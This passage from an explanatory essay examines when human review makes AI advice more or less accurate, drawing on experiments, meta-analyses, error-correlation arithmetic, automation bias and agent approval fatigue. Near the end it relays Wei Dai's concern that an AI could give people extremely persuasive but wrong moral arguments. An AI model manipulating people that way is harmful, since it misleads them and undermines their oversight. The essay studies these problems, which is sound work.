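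A court could let its best judges override the algorithm and require the others to follow its recommendations. But it takes many past cases to identify the best judges, and an unprecedented situation has none. Skill at spotting exceptions among ordinary defendants may not carry over to such a situation.

### How good a reviewer has to be

A human reviewer makes AI advice more accurate only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. Suppose an AI system gives the wrong answer in 40 of 100 novel cases. The reviewer catches and corrects 30 percent of these errors, or 12 answers. She also overrides 20 percent of the 60 correct answers, which spoils 12, so the error rate is still 40 percent.

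The same reviewer has a very different effect when the machine is more or less accurate.

| Machine's errors in 100 cases | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| 40 | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| 60 | 18 | 8 | 50 |

On familiar cases, where the AI is wrong one time in ten, the reviewer more than doubles the errors. When the AI is wrong more than half the time, she reduces them. If she corrects a share *c* of its errors and changes a share *s* of its correct answers to wrong ones, she breaks even when its error rate is s ÷ (c + s). Here *c* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.2, so the break-even error rate is 40 percent.

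This arithmetic somewhat supports the view that people matter most in new situations, because machines are most likely to be wrong there. But it assumes that the reviewer performs as well there as elsewhere. If novelty also confuses her, so that she catches 15 percent of the errors and changes 30 percent of the correct answers to wrong ones, the number of errors rises from 40 to 52.

In experiments, people often make AI advice worse when they change it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants who overrode an AI advisor that drew on several kinds of data were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Showing participants separate advice for each kind of data, along with explanations, raised the share of cases in which they followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. Nearly all of this gain came from accepting correct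 advice more often. The researchers detected no improvement in spotting wrong advice, so this kind of help is useful only when the advice is mostly right.

### Unfamiliar cases in the laboratory

Researchers usually train a model on part of a dataset, then test people and the model on different cases from the same dataset, so the cases are never of a new kind. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argued in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that this gives the model ideal conditions and leaves people little to add, so they deliberately introduced a distribution shift.

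Participants recruited online, 1,296 for each task, predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or guessed someone's profession from a short biography. For the two defendant tasks, the model was trained only on people aged about 25 or over, and half of the defendants in the test were younger. For the biography task, it was trained on longer texts, and half of the test biographies were shorter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from people and the model working separately.

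| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

Other participants, who worked with the model's help, did worse than the model alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, but they still didn't reliably beat the model. In the tasks about defendants, it narrowed mainly because the model's accuracy fell further than theirs. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time in those tasks, and neither the participants nor the model did much better than that on young defendants.

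*Over-trust* means accepting wrong advice. In the two tasks about defendants, people accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions when the cases were unfamiliar, as defenders of human review would hope. In the biography task, where people should have had better intuitions, unfamiliar cases did not reduce over-trust.

Some participants could also change a defendant's details, such as age, and see how the model's prediction changed. In those tasks, they found the help more useful than participants with ordinary explanations did, but they were no more accurate. They were more likely to name age and race as important, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

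The participants were online workers using simple models, and a 23-year-old defendant is not an unprecedented case, so the experiment tested only a mild form of novelty. It suggests that people aren't necessarily good at correcting a model just because the model does poorly on new cases.

### What the reviews of many experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings are largely about human reviewers.

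The researchers expressed every result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores typically vary. A *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average was better by half a standard deviation.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
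| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI advice improved people's performance considerably, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone. The last two rows are more informative than this average. People with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were already better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when people were worse than it.

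Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73 percent, for two tasks. People working alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine 55 percent of the time. With the AI they reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. For photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, and with the AI they reached 90 percent, better than either alone. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

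The method probably makes the average look slightly worse than it should. When two judges are about equally good, the higher score in a given experiment is partly due to luck, and the team is compared with that score. This effect can't explain a split as large as the one in the table.

The rule for whether to use a human reviewer depends on whether the human or the AI does better alone. In an unprecedented situation, nobody knows which does better, because both would first need to have handled a number of similar cases.

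In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and calculate the results. By October 2026 the project had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extracted figures may be wrong. The review covers only published, peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models well behind the current ones.

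Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it fits the evidence on epidemics, where the human crowd forecast cases better and the models forecast deaths better.

### When both make the same mistakes

A second judge is most useful when her errors differ from the first judge's. Suppose, in another invented example, that a person and a machine each estimate how many days a city's fuel will last, and someone takes the average. The person's typical error is *h* and the machine's is *a*. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, then

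variance of the average = (h² + a² + 2rha) ÷ 4

and the typical error is the square root of the variance. With h = 12 days and a = 10 days, the results are:

| Correlation | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 days |
| 0.65 | 10.0 days |
| 0.8 | 10.4 days |

When the person's and the machine's errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates gives an error more than a fifth smaller than the machine's, even though the person is less accurate. At an error correlation of 0.65, the average is no better than the machine alone, and at 0.8 it is worse. Giving the machine more weight avoids this loss, but even the best possible weights reduce the error only from 10 days to 9.98.

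Medical diagnosis is a favourable case for combining human and AI judgment. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. The physicians gave independent opinions that a formula combined with the models' answers, and no physician reviewed a model's answer. Written cases also leave out what a doctor learns from seeing the patient, and they describe conditions medicine has already named.

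Combining human and AI answers helps much less on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people and GPT-5-mini questions that tested knowledge, reading and the detection of deception. The model alone got 68.9 percent right. A rule that chose between the person's answer and the model's, based on how confident each was, got 69.3 percent.

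The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect rule for when to ask a person could have reached only about 78 percent accuracy. The actual rule gained less than half a percentage point, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is knowing when to ask a person. This is hardest in new situations, since a model's confidence depends on what it has learned.

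The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7. Most of the gain came from questions where a suggestion was right. Where the suggestions were wrong, people improved by 5.3 points, which could have been chance.

### Not knowing how good the machine is

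The fuel example assumes that someone knows the size of both errors and how closely they are related. In an unprecedented situation, a person normally doesn't know how closely the AI's answers track the truth. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what she can rely on in that case.

They prove that if the person's errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI is at least somewhat informative, some way of combining their estimates is certain to beat the person alone. Suppose the AI's estimate is higher than the person's. If the two usually err in opposite directions, the truth probably lies between the two estimates, so she should raise hers a little. If they usually err in the same direction, both estimates may be too high, and moving towards the AI's could make hers worse. She can then be sure of a gain only if the AI is informative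 enough, and she is uncertain enough, to outweigh their shared errors.

Byun and Wilder then measured how strongly the errors of people and GPT-5 models were correlated. The correlation was 0.22 on the social-science experiments that Hewitt and colleagues had collected, and 0.96 on ForecastBench. The ForecastBench figure probably exaggerates how alike the forecasters are, because when an event either happens or doesn't, the outcome shifts everyone's error in the same direction. If one forecaster always said 50 percent and another always said 55, their errors would be perfectly correlated even if neither had copied the other.

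The ForecastBench data also look odd. The human experts' average squared error was 0.514, about twice the error from always answering 50 percent. The superforecasters' published score on the benchmark's market questions was 0.083. A model that the researchers told to give an unreasonable forecast scored 0.216, much better than the experts. The questions may have been very unusual, or some forecasts may have been paired with the wrong outcomes. The result from the social-science experiments is therefore more trustworthy.

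Telling a model to disagree with people made its errors go in the opposite direction from people's in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset.

The study's test of *topic shift* is the part most relevant to new situations. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for combining human and AI predictions on every topic but one, then applied them to the topic they had left out. The squared error was about six times as large as with weights fitted to that topic for experiments on attitudes to immigration, and nearly seven times as large for experiments on race and ethnicity. On some topics the error rose little or not at all, and on ForecastBench's questions about prices the weights from other topics did better, perhaps because they were fitted to more data.

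With 43 experiments spread over ten topics, the estimates for any one topic are uncertain. Still, the variation between topics is a warning for anyone who has learned from past cases when to trust an AI advisor, because that knowledge can also become unreliable when the subject changes. Byun and Wilder found no reliable way to predict which topics would cause trouble.

### Trusting too much and too little

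Psychologists call the habit of going along with a machine *automation bias*. It can lead a person to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on a false alarm without checking it against other evidence, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite habit of ignoring a machine after seeing it make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks whose answers can be checked, such as diagnosing a fault, and algorithm aversion in predictions about people's future behaviour.

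AI agents make over-trust more likely because they carry out long tasks in many steps and often ask the user to approve an action before they continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which users keep clicking "yes" without paying attention. Waymo's cars stood still when their helpers fell behind, but a tired user may let an agent continue by approving steps she hasn't read.

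Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers look for shortcuts. They may take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced programmers may assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. The skills needed for careful review also fade with disuse, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position using evidence from many fields, and do not measure how often reviewers wrongly approve AI output.

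People do not always trust AI too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. When a team was right at first, wrong advice misled it 1.7 percent of the time. When the AI could have corrected a wrong answer, the team missed the chance 3.9 percent of the time. The strongest teams tended to use the AI too little and the weakest too much.

The same teams were much easier to mislead when their sources agreed. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to use available help 64.5 percent of the time. When a team was right but the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the AIs misled the team more than 10 percent of the time. People treat agreement as confirmation, which is reasonable when the sources are independent. But the same questions tend to be difficult for different language models, so a second model's agreement may add little evidence.

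### Having the person answer first

People are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. One remedy is for the person to answer first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which the person proposes a list of possible answers and the AI then edits it.

Suppose a doctor lists flu and pneumonia as possible diagnoses. The AI gives flu a 55 percent chance, tuberculosis 30 percent and pneumonia 3 percent. It uses a lower threshold for diagnoses on the doctor's list than for others. If the thresholds are 5 and 20 percent, the AI removes pneumonia and adds tuberculosis.

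Noorani and colleagues prove that this form of rule gives the shortest lists that meet two conditions. If the correct answer was on the person's list, the AI must remove it no more often than a preset limit. If the correct answer was missing, the AI must add it at least a preset share of the time. These conditions correspond to the spoiled and corrected answers in the reviewer example, but here the designer sets the limits rather than relying on the reviewer to meet them. In tests on images, numerical predictions and medical diagnosis, the combined lists were shorter than those of the person or the AI alone, included the correct answer more often, or both.

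The basic version needs past cases that resemble the new ones. Another version adjusts the thresholds after each case and makes no assumption about how cases change over time. It therefore suits new conditions better, but it needs the correct answer after every case. It could help a hospital in the third week of a new disease, once test results have come in, but it can't help much with the first patient or with a decision about war.

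### Reasons other than accuracy

There may be good reason for a person to decide even if she predicts no better than the machine, partly because many decisions depend on values as well as facts. A risk score can estimate how likely a child is to come to harm, but it can't determine how many needless investigations are acceptable to protect one child. Xu and colleagues argue that people are especially important to such judgments in unfamiliar situations, where an AI can't reliably work out what people want.

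Consent is another reason. A patient may refuse an operation that would probably help her, and her doctor must respect that even if she has misjudged the odds. But consent supports the authority of the person the decision affects, who is seldom the reviewer. For example, a judge's review of a defendant's score does not mean that the defendant has consented.

Officials and regulators often justify human review on grounds of accountability, since a court or a voter can hold a person responsible for a decision. Accountability doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Public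 scrutiny seems to have made the judges more cautious without making them better at telling who was dangerous.

A recommendation can also protect the decision-maker from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changes the consequences for the judge, who can point to it if a defendant commits a crime after release.

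Conversely, an organisation can use a person as cover for a machine. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take up Ben Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight can let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm. Some protections in European data-protection law apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so adding a nominal reviewer can remove them. It is also unfair to blame a reviewer who can't change the outcome. Wilson and colleagues call for more research on how people and machines work together in practice, including what the person can see, when she can intervene and whether her intervention has any effect.

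The argument from values assumes that people's values remain a good guide when everything else is new. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned this in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI trying to help could put people in situations so new, or give them so much power so quickly, that their moral ideas no longer applied or gave almost random answers. It could also produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

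Dai argued by analogy, not from an experiment. The bail judges who became harsher after one shocking case show a small-scale version of the problem, since a vivid event changed their decisions without giving them useful information. His argument doesn't show that a machine's values would be more reliable, because a machine that learns values from people may learn the same weaknesses. It does imply that speed is itself a danger, because people need time to argue about a question that their moral ideas never had to cover, and a reviewer with one minute to approve an answer has too little time for that.
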